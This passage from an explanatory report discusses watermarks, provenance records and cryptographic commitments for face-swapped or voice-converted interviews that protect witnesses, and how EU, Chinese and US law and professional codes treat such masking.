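In an unmarked picture each bit agrees by luck half the time. The chance that at most 7 of the 48 disagree is the number of ways to choose up to 7 bits, divided by the number of possible messages:

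87,825,941 / 2^48 = 0.0000003

This is about 3 in 10 million, almost the same as for the sound example. Allowing seven errors makes the watermark fairly robust. If compression flips each bit with a probability of 5%, the software still recognises 99.8% of marked pictures. The share falls to 90% if the probability is 10%, and to 6% if it is 25%.

A watermark detector can have a low false-alarm rate and still miss most fakes. If 300 of 1,000 deceptive clips came from services that mark their output, a perfect detector would miss the other 700. *Alania-2* reports that its developers don't yet watermark their audio, and anyone running open code can remove the step that adds the mark. Finding no watermark in a clip therefore gives almost no evidence about whether it is genuine.

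A watermark shows that a file passed through a particular program, but it doesn't prove that the events in the file are false. If somebody ran a genuine recording of a deputy minister through a service that added a watermark and changed little else, the deputy minister could point to the watermark as proof that the recording was fake.

Developers also have to decide who may check for the mark. Brookman wants each company to offer a tool that recognises its own products' output, which would let journalists check a suspicious clip. A fraudster could use the same tool to test whether he had damaged the mark enough to avoid detection. Restricting the tool to the company would prevent this, but a journalist on a deadline couldn't check a clip directly.

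### Provenance records

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states how it was made and edited. The main industry standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. ElevenLabs attached C2PA records to its audio by March 2025, according to Biometric Update. A record for the clerk's interview could work like this:

1. The editing software writes a statement, such as "face replaced, voice converted".
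2. It computes a hash of the finished video, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel.
3. It signs the statement and the hash with a private key that only the signer holds.
4. A viewer's software computes the hash again and uses the signer's public key to check the signature.

If the two hashes differ or the signature fails, somebody has changed the video or the statement since the signing. An accidental match is too unlikely to matter. The record is easy to lose because it is attached to the file rather than embedded in the picture. A viewer who films the screen gets a new file without the record, and a website may strip it out when compressing an upload.

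A watermark can survive compression but has room for only a few dozen bits, while a record can hold pages of detail. A company can combine them by using the watermark as a reference number for a record it keeps online. Neither can prove that the signer told the truth. If the political rival signs a record that says "face replaced to protect a witness", software will confirm the signature but provide no information about the actress.

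### When a mark exposes the witness

Marking a recording as altered is compatible with masking, and the clerk's broadcaster announces the change in a caption anyway. The danger comes from any other information the mark contains.

| What the mark contains | Who could use it to find the clerk |
|---|---|
| One code for all altered media | Nobody, from the mark alone |
| The name of the program | Nobody directly, but it helps an attacker choose his tools |
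| A code for the customer | The company, or anyone who gets its records |
| The speaker's voice embedding | Anyone with the decoder and recordings of likely speakers |
| A small copy of the original picture | Everyone |

The last row could happen because the C2PA standard allows a record to include a small picture of each file that went into an edit. This is useful for showing that a news photo was only cropped, but in a face swap the picture would show the clerk's own face and be attached to the video meant to hide it. A camera's record may also give the time and place of filming. The broadcaster should therefore start a new record for the masked video and leave the camera's record with the original footage.

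The harm from naming the program is less obvious. Recognisers are best at tracing a converted voice to its speaker when they have trained on speech converted by the same program, so an attacker who knows which program converted the clerk's voice knows what to train on. The label "Voice converted" is enough for viewers.

Marks from the original recording can also remain after a face swap, since the swap leaves the background unchanged. If the clerk filmed herself with a phone app that hides an account number in every picture, the number could remain in the part of the image that shows the wall behind her. A converted voice is less likely to keep such a mark because the converter builds new sound, but a broadcaster who mixes the original background noise back in might restore part of it.

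Codes for individual customers are what Brookman's advice about tracing fraud points towards. They raise the risk of false accusations too. Suppose a service gives each of a million customers a different 48-bit message and again accepts seven errors. An unmarked picture then has a million chances to resemble somebody's code:

1 − (1 − 0.00000031)^1,000,000 = 0.27

More than a quarter of unmarked pictures would wrongly match some customer's code. The service could require all 48 bits to agree, which would make false matches extremely rare. But if compression flips each bit with a probability of 10%, only 0.6% of marked pictures would still match. Identifying the customer therefore requires a longer message or a stronger mark than just showing that a picture has been altered.

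A service that copies any voice may still be justified in tracing its customers, because they include people like the callers who used the Italian defence minister's name. The case for tracing is much weaker for a service that offers only invented voices, because its customers can disguise themselves, as a romance scammer does, but can't copy a real person's voice.

### Disclosing the change but not the person

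In the safest design, a masking program puts the same code, meaning "altered", into everything it makes for every customer and keeps no list of who made what. The code protects people better if many programs share it, because one used only by a small newsroom would narrow the search for a masked person to that newsroom's contacts.

The publisher can also sign in place of the witness. The clerk's broadcaster would sign a record that contains its own name, a statement that the face and voice have been replaced, and a hash of the masked video. The record would include no picture of the original, no program name and no filming date. This partly solves the problem of the political rival who copies the broadcaster's caption, because he can't produce its signature. The signature doesn't help viewers who see a copy without the record.

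The broadcaster may later need to prove that the masked interview came from particular footage, for instance if the deputy minister sues. It can prepare for this with a commitment, a number that fixes the footage without revealing it. The broadcaster picks a long random number r, keeps it secret and publishes:

c = hash(original footage, r)

In court, it shows the judge the footage and r, and the judge's expert recomputes c. If someone had swapped in different footage after the broadcast, the result wouldn't match the original c. The ministry can't use c without r and the footage.

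The random number matters most for short pieces of information. If the broadcaster published a plain hash of the clerk's name, the ministry could hash the names of all 900 employees and find the match in less than a second. With a long random number added, the ministry would have to guess that number as well.

Once the broadcaster has destroyed the footage and r, the copies of c that remain online can't expose anyone, whereas the locked face in a reversible mask still could.

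Services that want to trace abusers could use a group signature, a cryptographic method that lets any member of a group sign a file. Readers can confirm that some member signed it, but only a designated manager can find out which one. A masking service could register its customers as members and appoint an outside body as manager, so that no employee of the service could look up the clerk. The manager would face the same court orders, thefts and threats as anyone who holds the key to a reversible mask.

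Deleting records on a schedule is less elegant, but any company can do it. *Alania-2* deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training and never stores speaker embeddings. A service that kept the link between a mark and a customer for 90 days could help a fraud victim who noticed quickly. If the clerk's interview went out six months after the masking, the link would be gone before the ministry knew to look for it. However, the customer has to trust the company to delete the records, and a fraud discovered after a year could not be traced through the mark.

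A shared watermark could also help people who mask their voices on the phone. A phone service that admits speech from one agreed masking tool, as Aloufi and colleagues proposed, could check for the tool's watermark. The watermark would have to survive the phone network, be short enough to detect in the first few seconds of a call, and be hard to copy onto other speech, or a fraudster could transfer it to a cloned voice.

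## Laws and professional rules on masking and impersonation

Since August 2026, European Union (EU) law has required the makers of face-swapping and voice-conversion programs to mark their output. Other laws determine whether a masked recording still counts as information about the person it hides, and when somebody may use another person's face or voice. Legislators aimed most of these rules at impersonators, so applying them to the ministry clerk takes some interpretation.

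### Is a masked recording still personal data?

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information about identifiable living people but not anonymous information. According to its preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the holder of the data or by anyone else, taking into account the cost, time and available technology. A face-swapped recording that was anonymous in 2022 may therefore no longer be anonymous once a program such as FaceTracer can identify the person under the swap.

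The clerk's interview would probably still be personal data, because the ministry could train such a program itself and already has its employees' photos. What she says may identify her without any software, and the broadcaster also knows who she is.

The same file can be personal data for one holder but not for another. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, addressed this in a case about a failed bank, Banco Popular Español. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) describes how the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. The board collected their comments and replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU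 judgement*. It then passed the coded comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the people who wrote them.

Data that can be linked to a person only with separately held information are called pseudonymised. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU Court of Justice held that whether such data are personal depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person (Inside Privacy, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*). It also held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, and that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data (Jones Day, *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision*, 2025). The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the ruling also applies under the GDPR because the definitions are identical (Baker Botts, *CJEU Clarifies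 Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*).

If a hospital uses a secret key to give its patients invented faces, as van Hoorn proposed, and sends the videos to a university, the videos remain personal data for the hospital, which holds the key. They may not be personal data for the university if it has no key and no other practical way to identify the patients. The hospital must still tell patients, when it films them, that the university will receive the videos. The situation is similar for a voice recording with Zheng and colleagues' hidden speaker watermark, because the institution that holds the decoder can identify the speaker.

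The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, had taken a stricter position in draft guidelines of January 2025. It treated pseudonymised data as personal even when somebody else holds the key. After the ruling, a hospital has a better argument, but it would need evidence that the university can't identify the patients. If an ordinary recogniser failed to match them, that would be weak evidence, because recognisers trained on swapped faces do far better.

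The ruling helps a broadcaster less, because a published interview also reaches the ministry. That doesn't make the broadcast illegal. The GDPR requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with journalism, and they have done so through exemptions that vary by country. But a broadcaster that sold its masked interviews to a detector developer couldn't assume that data protection law no longer applied to them.

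If a clerk's face in a video is replaced with a volunteer's, the video also contains the volunteer's personal data, so both people have rights over the recording. An invented face doesn't add anyone else's personal data unless it resembles someone closely enough to identify them.

### When a program has to mark its output

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop an AI system and supply it under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. The company that sells a face swapper is a provider, and a broadcaster that uses it on the clerk's interview is a deployer. A broadcaster that builds its own masking program is both a provider and a deployer.

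Providers must make sure that software can recognise their output as generated or altered. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt minor edits, such as blurring or pixelating a face. Face replacement must be marked. A broadcaster can therefore blur the clerk's face without triggering the duty, but cannot do so when swapping it for one that keeps her expressions. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the rules, lists blurring as exempt in one place and not exempt in another, but the final guidelines clearly exempt it.

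The rules are less clear for voices. The guidelines require a mark on realistic speech "in a specific person's voice" and exempt customised voices that help people with disabilities to communicate. They give no example of speech converted to an invented voice. The general test is whether the program has substantially altered the recording. Such a conversion probably meets that test because it replaces everything listeners hear of the speaker's identity, even if the words stay the same.

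The Commission's guidelines also limit what a mark may contain, in a way that favours witnesses. A provider doesn't have to record the file's history, and marking and detection should not involve processing information about who created the content. Tracing codes for individual customers, like those Brookman's advice points towards, would be hard to justify as part of this duty, so a provider that wanted them would need another legal basis.

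A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. For pictures, sound and video, it requires both an imperceptible watermark and digitally signed metadata with a time stamp. The time stamp shows when somebody processed the file, which could help an investigator. If the clerk masked her own interview on an afternoon when few of her colleagues were off work, the ministry could use the time stamp to narrow its list of possible sources. The broadcaster can avoid this by processing the footage on a later date unrelated to her movements.

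Providers that sign the code must also offer a free tool for checking whether their own mark is present. If people have to upload a file to use the tool, the code calls for limited storage or none. This matters to a journalist who wants to check a confidential recording before publishing it.

The duty in Article 50 to mark output covers a complete AI system released under an open licence, but not a component such as a model that other people build into their own software. An open-source app with a face swapper inside would have to mark its output, while developers who release only the swapping model might have no duty under Article 50.

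### Telling viewers that a face is artificial

The AI Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which it defines as AI-generated or altered pictures, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and its examples of "persons" include realistic AI-generated human personas. It doesn't matter whether the publisher meant to deceive anyone.

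The guidelines' examples of deepfakes don't include a disguised witness, but the clerk's interview fits the definition if some viewers would take the false face for hers. A viewer who switches on halfway through and misses the broadcaster's caption might do so, and the Commission tells deployers to consider children, older people and others who are easier to mislead. The sensible course for the broadcaster is to treat the interview as a deepfake and label it.

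The label must be clear at the latest when a viewer first encounters the video. Under the code of practice, Orrick reports, this means:

- for video, the EU's "AI" icon or an equivalent label at the start, after interruptions and at regular intervals;
- for sound alone, a short spoken notice in plain language at the start, with reminders in long or live recordings.

A note in the end credits is not enough. On radio, repeating the notice could interrupt a distressing account several times. A broadcaster that hasn't signed the code can use another method but has to show that it works.

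The AI Act has a lighter rule for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, whose disclosure must not spoil the work. Documentaries may qualify in some cases. If a work both informs and entertains, the informative purpose takes precedence and the ordinary rule applies. A new film like *Welcome to Chechnya*, whose purpose is to document persecution, would probably need the full label, so an opening caption like that film's might not be enough under the code. The faint halo around the refugees' faces wouldn't count, since viewers have to know what it means. The 2020 film itself is exempt because the duty doesn't apply to content made before 2 August 2026.

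A label that meets the law shows viewers only that AI generated or altered the content. The same icon would appear on the clerk's interview and on an openly labelled parody. The code encourages, but doesn't require, a second layer of information that distinguishes generated content from modified content. A broadcaster that wants people to believe the clerk also needs its own caption explaining why it changed her face and what it checked.

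### Who is exempt

The deepfake rule has no exemption for people in danger. Its outright exception covers uses that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, which could include a police video of a masked informant but not a similar video by a newspaper.

The deployer's duty doesn't apply to private individuals. If the clerk masks her own video at home and posts it under a false name, she doesn't have to label it, though the program she uses must still mark the file. The final guidelines give deepfakes that people post on social media in a personal capacity as an example of exempt use. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, thought the earlier draft might cover individuals who publish deepfakes on matters of public interest.

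This exemption protects a whistleblower acting alone, but it also covers a private individual who posts a video of a fabricated witness. That person would lose the exemption by acting for a political campaign or regularly earning money from such videos. The video could still break other laws, such as those on defamation, because complying with Article 50 doesn't make the content lawful.

Broadcasters and platforms that only pass on other people's altered video aren't deployers either. If the clerk emails a newsroom a file she has masked, the newsroom may have no duty under the AI Act to label it. The Commission still encourages it to keep existing labels and inform viewers, and other laws or professional codes may require it to do so. Very large platforms have separate obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act, where prominent labels on deceptive media are one possible way to reduce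 risk.

The research exemption covers systems and output used only for scientific research. A laboratory can compare unmarked face swaps made by its own research software, but it has to comply once the system or its output is used for another purpose. Data protection law and research ethics rules still apply inside the laboratory.

### The dispute over "realistic" content

In the *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026), eight media associations, including the European Broadcasting Union, opposed the Commission's wide definition of a deepfake. They said the Commission had replaced "existing" with "realistic" and gone beyond the Act. They also objected to judging content by its most easily misled viewer and to repeated labels. Viewers who see too many labels stop noticing them, an effect called "banner blindness", and may come to distrust reliable media.

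The final guidelines, published five weeks later, kept the wide definition. They aren't binding, so only the Court of Justice can settle what "existing" means. The associations' narrower reading of the word is fair, but it would work badly for masked interviews. A broadcaster could put an invented face on a witness without telling anyone, and a political rival could do the same with an actress, even though viewers have as much interest in knowing about an invented face as about a copied one.

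Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Authorities have had almost no time to bring cases that would show how they treat disguises.

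By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code of practice, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. Of the six voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested, only Resemble AI signed. The others may comply by different means, but they have to persuade each authority that asks.

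### China's labels

China introduced similar rules earlier. Since September 2025, its labelling measures have required services to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead the public, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users when they find it, or when they suspect that a file without one is synthetic. The EU requires less of platforms that only host such content.

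China's hidden label includes the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the service must then explain the user's own duty to label it and keep records of the request for at least six months. Earlier rules, in force since January 2023, require services to verify their users' real identities. They also require services that edit faces or voices to have users get separate consent from the person whose features are edited.

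The consent rule would help the deputy minister, whose face somebody wants to copy. The other provisions would endanger the clerk, because a Chinese masking service would know her name and the reference number in her video could lead an official to the service's records. The EU tells providers to keep the creator's identity out of the mark, which makes both fraud and masked witnesses harder to trace.

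### Whose face or voice somebody may use

Some laws on copying a real person apply to the tool's maker, others to the person who publishes the copy or places the call, and others to platforms. The table shows whom each law binds and how it treats an invented donor. The last two rows describe legislation as proposed in 2025.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | Invented donor |
|---|---|---|---|
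| EU ban on intimate deepfakes (December 2026) | Toolmakers and professional users | Intimate images of an identifiable person without consent | Outside, unless the body identifies someone |
| US ruling on AI voices in calls (2024) | Callers | Calls in an artificial voice without the recipient's consent | Covered |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | People who publish, and platforms | Intimate images of an identifiable person without consent | Outside, unless the body identifies someone |
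| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | Users and some toolmakers | Unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness | Outside |
| US NO FAKES bill (2025) | Users, some toolmakers, platforms | Unauthorised digital replicas | Outside |
| Danish proposal (2025) | People who publish, with removal by platforms | Realistic imitations of a person | Outside |

The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The ban covers sexual and nude images, video and sound. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, providers break it by supplying a tool meant for making such material, or one that predictably produces it without much technical modification and lacks adequate safeguards. Professional users break it only if they use a tool to make such material.

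The second test for providers covers ordinary face-swapping apps. Most of the phone apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested made nude images without restriction, so these apps now need effective filters to stay on the EU market. Apps already on the market get no grace period.

AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), a campaign group's comments on the draft, argued that the ban should generally leave out depictions of people who don't exist. The final text leaves them out by covering only identifiable people. A dermatologist who puts an invented face on a photo of a patient's bare chest should therefore not breach the ban if the patient can't be recognised. If the patient can be recognised, their explicit consent should be enough. The filters that the ban encourages may still block the photo.

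In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on unwanted phone calls. Callers who use one generally need the recipient's prior consent, whether or not the voice imitates a real person. The ruling makes no exception for masking. A patient who has arranged a call with a doctor could rely on the doctor's consent, but it is less clear whether an anonymous source who calls a reporter in a converted voice has the reporter's consent. The FCC was concerned with mass calls, so a prosecution seems unlikely.

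Enforcement after the New Hampshire robocall relied on older rules. Steve Kramer was fined for calling from a false number, not for using a copy of Biden's voice. Lingo Telecom, a company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges that included impersonating a candidate. The case gives little support to the idea that the authorities needed a law against copied voices.

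The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't regulate tools and doesn't apply to the clerk's interview. It also wouldn't help the deputy minister against a fake clip of him confessing to bribery, because the clip isn't intimate.

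Several US states go further. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects everyone's voice and likeness, not only celebrities'. It also lets people sue the maker of a tool whose primary purpose is to produce somebody's voice or likeness without authorisation. This might cover a service that sells copies of famous singers' voices. It would much less clearly cover a general face swapper such as InSwapper, because the user decides whose face to put in. A tool that swaps in only invented faces or voices is well outside it.

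State laws can also conflict with free speech protections and federal law. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. One required large platforms to block such content, which conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill that US senators reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a national right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. It would exempt some news and documentary uses, unless viewers would mistake the replica for an authentic recording. Denmark's government proposed using copyright law for a similar purpose in 2025. Its proposal would let people object when others share realistic imitations of their face, body or voice without consent, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. Parody and satire would remain legal.

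If a volunteer agrees to let the clerk use their face, that satisfies all these likeness laws, provided the agreement covers the actual use. The laws don't help the clerk if an opponent invents a witness to contradict her.

### What newsrooms and film-makers expect

Professional rules differ on whether to disguise people with software. The Associated Press forbids its photographers and editors to obscure a person's face with editing tools. Photographers have to hide the person when they take the picture, for example by shooting from behind. The BBC's editorial guidance accepts disguise in editing. It recommends blurring rather than pixelation, which software can sometimes reverse, and having a second person re-speak the words rather than distorting the original recording. The advice on voices fits the poor results of frequency shifting in the VoicePrivacy contest.

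The *Paris Charter on AI and Journalism*, which Reporters Without Borders and partner organisations published in 2023, asks newsrooms to avoid AI content "mimicking real-world captures and recordings" or realistically impersonating actual people. Read literally, this would rule out the clerk's swapped face, even with a caption. But the charter presents the rule as a way to avoid misleading the public, and a clearly labelled disguise doesn't mislead anyone about the face, so an editor who follows the charter's purpose could use one.

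Documentary makers have been more open to the technique. The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of researchers who find historical footage for films, published guidelines on generative AI in 2024. It asks film-makers to be transparent with their colleagues, contributors and audience, and to record what they generated and how. For a masked interview, such a record is useful in a dispute, but a thief could use it to identify the person. A production should therefore keep the description of the method apart from anything that names them.

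The clerk whose face is hidden and the volunteer whose face replaces it need to agree to different things. The clerk has to know that a broadcast can't be withdrawn and that future recognition software may defeat a mask that works today. She should also see and hear the finished disguise, since she is the best judge of which gestures or phrases her colleagues would recognise. The volunteer has to know whose words the face will accompany and where the film will be shown. In some countries, volunteers might face threats from people who mistake them for the witness.

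If the broadcaster relies on consent under the GDPR, the volunteer can withdraw it at any time, and the broadcaster may then have to stop showing the film or mask every scene again. A contract for the use of the face is more stable, but it is less fair if the volunteer can't leave it when the danger increases. Using an invented face instead of a volunteer's avoids the problem.

### Hospitals and research

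American hospitals can remove patients' data from the scope of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, by deleting 18 kinds of identifier or by having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. The identifiers include voice prints and full-face photographs "and any comparable images". Regulators wrote the list long before convincing face swaps existed, and it is unclear whether a swapped face counts as a comparable image of the patient. The expert route suits masked video better, provided the expert tests the mask with a recogniser trained on faces swapped by the same program.

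The GDPR has no such list, so a hospital could satisfy the American rule and still hold personal data under European law. This might happen with a recording of a patient describing a rare illness and a small home town, if the hospital overlooked those details.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, warns that covering the eyes in a photograph doesn't adequately hide a patient's identity. If a patient might still be identifiable, the committee expects the patient to see the manuscript and agree to publication. Authors who alter identifying features should assure editors that the changes don't distort the scientific meaning. Photos of skin diseases altered with the face-swapping tools that Park and colleagues tried would not meet this last requirement, and brightened photos might not either.

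Ethics committees usually review how researchers collect recordings, and have less influence over the software they release. Oversight of releases falls to conferences and journals. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist that covers how they will safely release data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as image generators and collections scraped from the internet. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, so the checklist encourages them to think about misuse but doesn't stop a release.

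Masked people also need norms for publishing tracing programs such as FaceTracer and TRIDENT. Their release terms could follow those for the *HEAR* speech data, under which approved researchers promise not to identify the speakers. The terms would have to allow identification in approved fraud investigations, and someone would have to decide which police forces qualify.
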